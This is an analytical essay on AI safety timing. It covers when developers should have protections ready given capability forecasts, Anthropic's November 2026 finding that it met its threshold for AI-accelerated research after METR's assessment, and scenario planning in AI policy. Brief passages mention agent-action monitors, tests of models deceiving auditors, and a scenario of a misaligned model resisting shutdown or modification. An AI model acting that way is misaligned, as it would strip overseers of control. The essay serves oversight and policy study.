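For protections that take a long time to prepare, the formula gives an alert level that models have already passed. With a year of preparation and a doubling time of 105 days, the alert for a 100-hour threshold would be 2.7 hours. GPT-5 was close to that in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed it later that year. A developer that waited for a higher score before starting a year-long security project would start too late, so it has to begin such projects based on a forecast.

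### Why the median is usually the wrong deadline

A company that aims for the median date in its forecast has a 50% chance of being late. That is a good plan only if being a month late is as bad as being a month early.

Let *c_early* be the cost of each month in which protections are in place before the capability arrives. It includes computing power, staff time and the annoyance of legitimate users whose requests the safeguards block. Let *c_late* be the cost of each month in which the capability exists without the protections, mainly the added risk of serious harm. Suppose the company considers finishing one month later. If the capability has not arrived by then, the company saves *c_early*, and if it has, the company pays *c_late*. With *p* as the probability that the capability has arrived, the expected saving and the expected cost balance when

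(1 − *p*) × *c_early* = *p* × *c_late*

which gives

*p* = *c_early* / (*c_early* + *c_late*)

The best readiness date is the date when the probability that the capability has arrived reaches this fraction. Retailers use the same reasoning to decide how much stock to order when running out costs more than having some left over.

For the forecaster in the opening example, who gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, the rule gives these dates:

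| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Probability of arrival by the deadline | Best readiness date |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | End of 2028 |
| 3 times as high | 25% | December 2027 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | Mid-2027 |
| 19 times as high | 5% | April 2027 |
| 99 times as high | 1% | February 2027 |

If each month of being late costs nine times as much as each month of being early, the best date to act is the 10th percentile, a year and a half before the median. A company that aimed for the median would be about six months late on average, counting on-time cases as zero. Aiming for the 10th percentile reduces the average delay to about a week. The company would pay for early protection for about a year longer on average, but its total expected cost would be half as high.

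The rule treats every late month as equally harmful. If even a short gap could be disastrous, for instance because thieves need only one successful attempt to copy a model, the best date to act is even earlier.

### When the best date is already out of reach

Suppose a forecast has the same shape as the one above, its 10th percentile is 6 months away, and the protections take 12 months. There is then about a 27% chance that the capability arrives before the protections are ready. A manager who looked only at the median would miss this risk, because the median is about 22 months away and seems to leave ten months to spare.

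The company should start immediately rather than fall back on the median, even though it can't meet the best date, because any further delay makes things worse. If a late month is nine times as bad as an early one, finishing in month 13 instead of month 12 adds 0.27 × 9, or about 2.4, to the expected harm from being late and removes only 0.73 from the expected burden of protecting early. The net loss is about 1.7, measured in months of early protection.

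The same method shows how much the company should pay to speed up the work. Cutting the work from 12 months to 9 is worth about 3.9 months of early-protection costs, while cutting it from 9 to 6 is worth only another 1.3. A moderate acceleration is therefore likely to be better value than an extreme one.

A temporary measure might help more than either. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or storing a model's weights on an isolated network. If the company could put such a measure in place within three months, the chance of the capability arriving before adequate protection would fall from 27% to under 3%.

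The company can also delay the capability, at least in its own models, by training more slowly or stopping, but this can put it at a disadvantage to competitors. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged such a disadvantage from pausing work on its most capable models in September. In the same proposal, OpenAI called for every developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

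Under a rule like that, a company whose protections were late would have to wait, so the public would not be exposed to an unprotected model. *c_late* would then be mostly the cost of idle researchers and lost sales, and the company could reasonably accept a later readiness date. But it would still need a good alert to notice the threshold in time to stop. Its rivals would also need to stop, because one company's pause would not keep another from developing the capability.

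### Objections to the rule

The costs are uncertain, but *c_late*, the cost of each month without protection, can be roughly estimated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, experts estimated that more capable AI would raise the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, or by about 0.1 percentage points a month. Such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so each month of added risk means at least 100 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, in line with the values that US regulators use, a month without protection costs about $1 billion. A ratio of nine to one would then justify spending up to about $110 million a month on early protection. The experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also covers all AI models together, while one company's safeguards would remove only part of the risk.

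The rule needs only one ratio, which is how many times worse it is for the protections to be a month late than a month early. Large disagreements about this ratio can have modest effects on the best date. In the table above, ratios of 9 and 99 give dates less than five months apart. If a month late is at least three times as bad as a month early, the best date is December 2027 or earlier.

A more serious difficulty is that the company pays for early protection, while most of the harm from late protection falls on others. If a month of late protection cost the company only a third as much as a month of early protection, it would minimize its own expected costs by waiting until the 75th percentile, which for this forecaster is February 2031. The rule therefore gives a good date only if the company counts harm to the public, or if regulation or liability makes it do so.

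The 10th percentile is a guess, which is another possible objection to the rule. Forecasters have little data on unlikely events, and the previous section's examples include some very poor estimates of them. But the median is a guess too, and the rule doesn't depend on much of what is hardest to estimate, such as whether the last tenth of the probability falls in the late 2030s or the 2080s. The best date does depend on the early part of the curve. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and the real chance is 20%, the 10th percentile moves about two and a half months earlier. If the real chance is 5%, it moves about three months later. Errors of this size are smaller than the year and a half between the 10th percentile and the median.

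People who disagree about the median date may still agree about how early AGI could arrive, as the three AI Futures Project forecasters did in August. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because they used the same forecasting model and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AGI much later. A company can at least ask forecasters for an early percentile, which few surveys make prominent, and revise it whenever a new AI model comes out.

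The strongest objection to early protection is that it takes resources and can slow research. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that stronger security has delayed its research. Google argues that the highest levels of security would probably slow innovation too much to be worthwhile for models that help with cyberattacks. Protections built early may also address the wrong threat. Google leaves some decisions until a model reaches a threshold because it can't always predict which protections a more advanced model will need.

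These costs all count toward *c_early*, and if they are large, the best date is later. But companies can often reduce them by preparing measures before they need to use them. Engineers can build and test a monitoring system now and leave most of it switched off until an alert. The company then pays for the engineering early but avoids months of computing costs and blocked requests. It can also start with measures that are useful against many threats, such as protecting model weights, and leave the specialised ones until it knows more. Waiting works only if the alert leaves enough time to switch everything on and fix what breaks.

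### Planning for early arrival or for the whole range

The readiness rule suits protections that last. If a company has them in place by mid-2027 and the capability doesn't arrive until 2032, they will only need updates. Other work takes years to produce results or is useful in only one kind of future, and people disagree about which part of the distribution of arrival dates it should be planned around.

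The argument for planning across the whole range of dates is that a plan made for one period may not suit another. A plan for 2028 can assume roughly today's leading companies, technology and governments. By 2035 the leading companies may have failed, chips may come from different countries, and voters who have lost jobs to AI may support laws that look impossible now. The forecaster in the example gives about a 51% chance that the capability arrives during the current US presidential term, 34% for the next term and 15% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely period would therefore have about a 49% chance of being unprepared.

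Officials facing uncertainty are also tempted to choose whichever credible date suits them, or to wait until the experts agree. They may not agree until the capability has arrived, when only crude emergency measures will be left. Planning for the whole range of credible dates means taking some measures now in case the capability arrives early and others, such as training specialists, founding institutions and doing basic research, in case it arrives late.

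Whether slow projects are worthwhile depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose a project takes five years, helps only if it finishes before the capability arrives, and would then do three times as much good as the best quick project. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years should reduce the project's expected value by a fifth, which still leaves it clearly better than the quick one. If the forecaster gives an 80% chance instead, the slow project keeps only a fifth of its value, and the quick project is better.

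People who would concentrate on early arrival usually accept that the range of possible dates is wide, but they argue that effort does more good if the capability comes soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each contribution counts for more, and planners can design measures for companies and laws that already exist. There is probably also more harm to prevent, because society will have had less time to prepare. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if the capability comes late, whereas a ten-year programme is little help if the capability arrives in two years.

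The two views disagree largely about how quickly returns to effort diminish and how much work has already gone into preparing for early and late arrival. Suppose the two are equally likely, but a given amount of effort does three times as much good if arrival is early. If each extra hour of work is as useful as the last, all the effort should go to preparing for early arrival. If returns diminish so that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the best split is in proportion to probability times usefulness, which gives three-quarters of the effort to early arrival and one-quarter to late.

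People disagree about whether preparation for early arrival is neglected. Some advocates of broad planning think governments neglect it, while specialists in AI safety may already be putting too much effort into it. Others reply that even the specialists spend much of their time on research that could not produce results within a few years. Both could be right about different parts of the field, and nobody seems to have a good count of who is working on what.

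A developer faces a milder version of this choice because late protections are still worth having. Suppose a company can complete a basic security upgrade in six months and a much better one in three years. The example forecast gives about a 64% chance that the capability arrives before the better upgrade is finished, so the basic upgrade is urgent. But the better one would still protect every model the company trains after 2029, so the company should start both now if it can afford to.

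## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Under most safety frameworks, a developer strengthens its protections when tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic can also meet its threshold for automated research by forecasting its own progress, as it did in November 2026. This is the fullest public case so far of a forecast triggering a safety policy. Over the preceding nine months, estimates rose and Anthropic reworded the threshold twice.

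### Two ways to meet the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains the current wording of the threshold. The threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it thinks its models are probably strongest there and that much faster AI research could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

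Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has three parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
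- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic uses two baselines for the normal rate. One is the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research. The other is the fastest rate it has sustained under those conditions over at least three generations of models. The new rate has to be double both, so a slow period in the company's history can't make the threshold easier to meet.

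The policy does not specify how likely or how soon a doubling must be for Anthropic to "expect" it. Anthropic could declare the threshold met when it considers a doubling slightly more likely than not, or only when it is nearly sure. The expected doubling could be a month or two years away.

### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Anthropic explains doubled progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubled progress fits two such years into one, so the effective scaleup is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

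If computing power still only triples, the other factor of 27 has to come from better algorithms. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, so AI would have to make algorithmic research go three times as fast, not twice.

Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by much less than doubling the pace, because research also depends on computing power. Under Ryan Greenblatt's rule for converting output into pace, twice the output gives about 1.5 times the pace, which means a yearly scale-up of about 25-fold. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output.

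Kwa (2026) estimated from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code that its researchers' output had more than doubled by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But if the threshold had been doubled productivity, Anthropic might have had to declare it met by the summer.

The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic later admitted that this could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity. In April, the company specified doubled progress and called the change a clarification.

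In July Anthropic also decided that merely offsetting a slowdown in progress would not meet the threshold, since there might be no reason to expect further acceleration. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI brought it back up to the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement by AI, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

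In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi found the new wording acceptable but harder to parse. Zvi objects more to companies adjusting such rules when a model is about to cross them, and thinks they should need a much stronger reason to do so. Both of Anthropic's edits removed an easier way to meet the threshold while its research was speeding up. But they delayed the finding by a few months at most, and the July wording fits the danger better than a measure of productivity would.

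### The February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low", the most confident rating among the four kinds of catastrophic risk it covered. Claude Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought it was far from able to automate all the work research requires.

METR reviewed this part of the report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR noted that Anthropic had argued only against full automation. AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced the researchers, and METR thought this could also contribute to a catastrophe. By the autumn, AI was affecting Anthropic's pace mainly by speeding up researchers' work rather than replacing them.

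The case also depended heavily on evidence the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the published evidence. It accepted the rating only because of evidence that came out after the model's release. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but an outsider could not have known that from Anthropic's argument.

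### The August report and the system cards

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. The company said AI made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and judged that it had not met the threshold.

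Anthropic was less sure of this than it had been in February, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but the February rating was "very low".

The August report also revealed an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company was not slowing its development overall. Zvi compared two of the model's results. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, about a month's progress at the old rate. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos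 Preview. A model can therefore become much more useful for research while scoring only slightly higher on the index Anthropic uses to measure the pace of its progress.

In November METR reviewed the August report and concluded that it had understated the acceleration. Some of the evidence for a doubling didn't exist in August, because Anthropic hadn't finished training two of the models involved. But the policy also covers what the company expects, and the August report, which described the position in mid-July, could have included a forecast for the autumn.

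Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale for AI's role in research, from 0, where AI is not involved, to 5, where it works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. The share of Anthropic's measured AI research at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No area had reached level 5, so Anthropic was still well short of the threshold's first condition, replacing all its researchers with AI.

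The estimates of acceleration rose during the autumn. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave an estimate of about 1.7 times.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

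METR saw far more than any outsider had before. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and the company's forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the most sensitive subjects were off limits, and met frequently with two of the company's leading specialists in measuring acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

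The main published measurement of acceleration uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, reports that the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. An analyst plots the scores against time and fits one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first.

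With the break in October 2025, the ratio was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in a year as in the previous two.

The ratio can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the break. In April, Anthropic made similar calculations that included Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Mythos Preview was far above the old line, so fitting the new line over a short second period made its slope very steep. The next model, Opus 4.7, was close to the old line.

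By November there were more models to fit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased ones, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi argues that these internal models rule out describing Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, although the released models alone would still allow that description. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included these newer models.

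METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR gave no probability for this range, though Zvi calls it a confidence interval. The range reflects the evaluators' judgement about everything they saw, while the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty in the slopes.

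Most of the METR team members who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about 2, but not everyone on the team agreed. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely beforehand. Research tends to have diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so doubling the pace would take a very large increase in other inputs.

### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff told the evaluators that AI mostly assisted people and made few contributions entirely on its own.

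If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This matches the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. Anthropic's policy requires the total pace to double and automation to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so a share well below 80% could be enough.

METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. This finding is relevant to the third part of the threshold, the likelihood of even greater acceleration. But METR was not confident in the finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

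### Doubts about the index and the baseline

The index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do less clearly defined work. METR lists this as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. It also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and Model 2's results on the researcher test are consistent with that.

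The baseline is a bigger problem for anyone applying the policy. METR noted that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The policy guards against this by using the fastest rate sustained over an extended period as the baseline. For example, if Anthropic's best three generations had improved 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

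The switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could also make the baseline look slow. In industry-wide data from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, apparently because of these models. After an initial jump, their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before Anthropic had released a reasoning model, so some of the acceleration might come from a better training method and not from AI doing research.

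The estimated ratio could also be too low. AI already gave researchers some help in 2025, so the pace without AI would have been slower than the baseline and the true ratio higher. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't weigh most of these doubts themselves because METR's report of about 100 pages was published without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence under its right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and those conclusions did depend on it.

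Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

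This is a good reason to keep a training method secret, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Full publication might not have settled the question either, because much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### The November determination

METR's measurement was just below the doubling the policy requires. Treating its interval as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio was 2 or more. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

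On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, so it did not have to decide whether 1.9 was close enough to 2. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

It was reasonable to expect further acceleration. Estimates of the acceleration had risen from at least 1.5 to 1.9 since September, AI was leading a growing share of the research, and METR had found no clear obstacle to further gains. The rise partly reflects the addition of newer models, so it doesn't cleanly measure how fast the pace was changing. Still, a company with those figures would have needed a good reason to expect no further acceleration.

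On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering the speed of the company's progress, its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. The analysis could fill the main gap in the policy's wording by stating what date and probability Anthropic means by "expect".

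### What the finding required

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, because it no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do. The policy instead lists protections that the company plans to have at this level:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all important AI development work, which AI searches for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
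- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including attempts to deceive the company's own auditing methods
- an internal team that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards better than the participants in its public bug bounty programme do
- published risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

Some of this work began well before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, and a second system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

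Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this level should make a strong argument that even a top state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse them. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

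Several firmer duties depend on further conditions, most of which refer to a "highly capable" model. The policy defines this as a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Duty | Condition | Position after 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Full outside review of a risk report | The report covers a highly capable model, and redactions prevent readers from judging the risk | Unclear, because Anthropic's finding concerned its expected progress and not a particular model |
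| Published analysis within 30 days | Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than those it has already analysed | An expectation about future models is not enough |
| Delay development until there is a strong safety case | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Unlikely to apply, since OpenAI's latest model is about level with Anthropic's |
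| Delay development until protections match competitors' | All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong safety arguments | Anthropic would need strong evidence about every one of them |

The first row shows a flaw in the policy. Anthropic can meet the threshold because of models it has not built yet, but it only has to get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Read literally, the policy doesn't bring the review forward when the threshold is met early. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating its November finding as enough to require the review. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one.

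The outside review would be a substantial change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested one for the August report but did not. Under the full procedure, a reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, then comments publicly on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

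Anthropic's most visible change that month was its decision to postpone its next large training run by at least six weeks. The threshold did not clearly require this.

### Acting on an expectation

The argument for including "expect" in the policy is that measurements would confirm a doubling too late. The lower end of METR's interval is about four-fifths of its central estimate. If Anthropic's interval were equally wide, its estimate would have to reach about 2.5 times the normal pace before it could be confident that the pace had doubled. In the policy's example, 2.5 times the normal pace means a 243-fold scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold at double the pace. Even at exactly double the normal pace, waiting six months for better data would allow a normal year's worth of progress.

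An expected doubling is much harder for outsiders to check than an observed one. Anyone could compare a claim of an observed doubling with the scores of Anthropic's released models on Epoch AI's public index, but the company's expectations depend on internal forecasts for models that no outsider has used. Anthropic could also choose when to announce its expectations. A company about to sell shares has reason to disclose a serious risk before investors can accuse it of hiding one, and it might also benefit from the impression that its AI is improving itself. Both motives are less of a concern here because METR, an independent group, had reached a similar view of Anthropic's pace five days earlier.

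The light duties attached to the threshold also made it easier for Anthropic to act early. If the expected acceleration doesn't arrive, the company will have spent money on monitoring, security and outside review, most of which is useful anyway. If meeting the threshold had required an automatic halt, a false alarm would have been very expensive, giving Anthropic a strong incentive to forecast slightly less than a doubling. A stricter policy would therefore need someone outside the company to judge how much acceleration it can reasonably expect.

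Zvi suggests that Congress should subpoena METR's full report. A less drastic option would be for METR to score Anthropic's forecasts. Anthropic has already shown METR its predictions for a future model, so METR could keep a dated copy and later announce how accurate the predictions were, without publishing the figures. After a few models, outsiders would know how much to trust Anthropic's forecasts.

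## Whether scenario planning changes release and safety decisions

Scenario planners describe several futures, work out what they would do in each, and look for actions that make sense in most of them. They don't need to know which future is likely, whereas Anthropic acted on a forecast when it declared its research threshold met in November. AI developers, regulators and governments all use versions of scenario planning, but it is hard to show that the method has changed what a company released or how it protected a model.

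### How the method works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the uncertainties that matter most to the decision, often just two.
2. Combine their possible outcomes into a few distinct futures, and describe each in enough detail that people can imagine working in it.
3. Try each proposed action in every future. A robust action is useful in most futures and wasteful in none, while a contingent action is useful in some and wasteful in others.
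4. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving, so that the planners know when to take the contingent actions.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a dangerous hacking capability will arrive by the end of 2027 or after 2031, and also doesn't know whether its rivals will protect their models well. Combining these two uncertainties gives four scenarios.

| Action | Early, careful rivals | Early, careless rivals | Late, careful rivals | Late, careless rivals |
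|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights against theft | Useful | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Start a five-year research project on safeguards | Too slow to help | Too slow to help | Useful | Useful |
| Stop training until protections are ready | Useful | Disputed | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |

Protecting the weights makes sense in every scenario, so the developer can begin before knowing when the dangerous capability will arrive or how careful its rivals will be. The case for the research project depends on the arrival date, and the case for stopping depends on both the date and how careful the rivals are. A jump in hacking scores well above the trend would suggest early arrival, and a rival's release of a comparable model without tested safeguards would suggest that rivals are careless.

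Many scenario planners give no probabilities. This lets people who disagree about dates plan together, but without probabilities they can't judge how much to spend on an action that is useful only in some scenarios. A five-year project is a much better investment if dangerous capabilities are 80% likely to arrive late than if they are 20% likely to, so the developer eventually needs a forecast too.

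The US and French governments began using scenario planning in the 1950s. Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the late 1960s, and other companies adopted it after Shell handled the 1973 oil crisis well. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used it.

### Evidence from outside AI

The best-known evidence is anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., with its 3,500 shops, in 2001. UPS's managers had considered four scenarios, and one about a deregulated global market convinced them to invest in retail. An anecdote like this can't show what UPS would have done without the scenarios.

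In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report finding only three experiments on scenario planning in the literature, all with students. Two measured its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning made them less influenced by how a problem was worded. It also improved the quality of their decisions, as rated by the students themselves, more than conventional planning tools did.

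Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops in which professional transport planners, including company executives and government officials, assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. The planners first said which investments they would make and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each planner to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. After each group discussed its scenario, its members individually divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that scenario, and each vetoed one to three as wasteful. The planners then answered the original questions again. Finally, all the groups compared their results, and the planners answered the questions a third time.

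In the first workshop, the experts changed 55% of their judgments, either the recommendation or their confidence in it. In the second, they changed 69%. But they became no more or less confident overall, with average confidence in the second workshop at 0.811 before and 0.814 after. In the first workshop, support for the investments fell from 80% of recommendations to 73%. The experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making an investment.

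The workshops had no control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have changed as many minds. The random assignment does support the narrower finding that experts who worked with a single scenario became more favourable to investments that were useful in it and less favourable to those that weren't. Somebody who reads only *AI 2027* will therefore probably become more favourable to whatever would be useful if dangerous capabilities arrived soon, whether or not that is likely. Comparing several scenarios partly corrects for this.

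None of this shows that the changed judgments were better, because the outcome of a 30-year investment depends on too many other things and companies rarely publish their planning. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) studied four companies and found that participants shifted towards more intuitive ways of deciding. That shift could help managers whose experience fits the situation, but it is less reassuring for decisions about AI capabilities that nobody has dealt with before.

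Organisations can also produce good scenarios and ignore them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre worked as an integrator alongside commercial and foreign partners. Most leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own, which kept the centre dominant. The team's scenarios did not shape the strategy they were written for, but the integrator idea survived and later led to partnerships with industry.

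Requiring companies to use scenarios doesn't solve this. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that reported climate scenarios. Many treated the work as "box-ticking". Most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the scenarios had informed their strategy, and only some could point to a change in investment or risk management. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) describes managers at a US transport company who didn't want to present their electric-truck scenarios to top executives because the scenarios might look like fiction. Schoemaker and Phadnis conclude that companies benefit only if they link scenarios to their other processes. Safety frameworks could provide that link for AI developers.

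### Scenarios in AI policy

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most explicit requirement for scenario planning. Under Measure 2.2, developers must write "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They then use the scenarios to model the risk, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they may not proceed, so on paper a scenario can stop a release.

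These scenarios describe ways a model could cause harm, such as a criminal group using it to attack a hospital network. They need not describe different futures for the industry. The Code comes closer to the classic method in requiring warning signs. A developer must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for releasing a model. But the developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so box-ticking is as much a risk here as it was in Australia.

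Google DeepMind's thresholds also start from accounts of how harm might happen. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes new protocols for a scenario in which a misaligned model interferes with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. Because a model could do this without being released, Google extended its safety reviews, which had covered external launches, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The scenario changed the company's review rules, but no public decision yet shows that the new rules have changed a deployment.

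Anthropic's policy covers three scenarios involving its competitors. As the previous section described, the company promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if every rival with a comparable model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds a third. If a rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development. None of the three covers a close race against a careless rival, the disputed box in the table above. Anthropic says it might still pause then, but concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

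In October 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five broader scenarios for AI in 2030, based on uncertainties such as how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how well countries cooperate. One has highly capable AI that behaves unpredictably, another has widespread misuse of many less capable systems, and a third has disappointing progress. The office wrote them to help officials test policies and gave no probabilities. Three years later, disappointing progress looks unlikely, so officials who gave all five scenarios equal attention would have spent a fifth of their effort on it.

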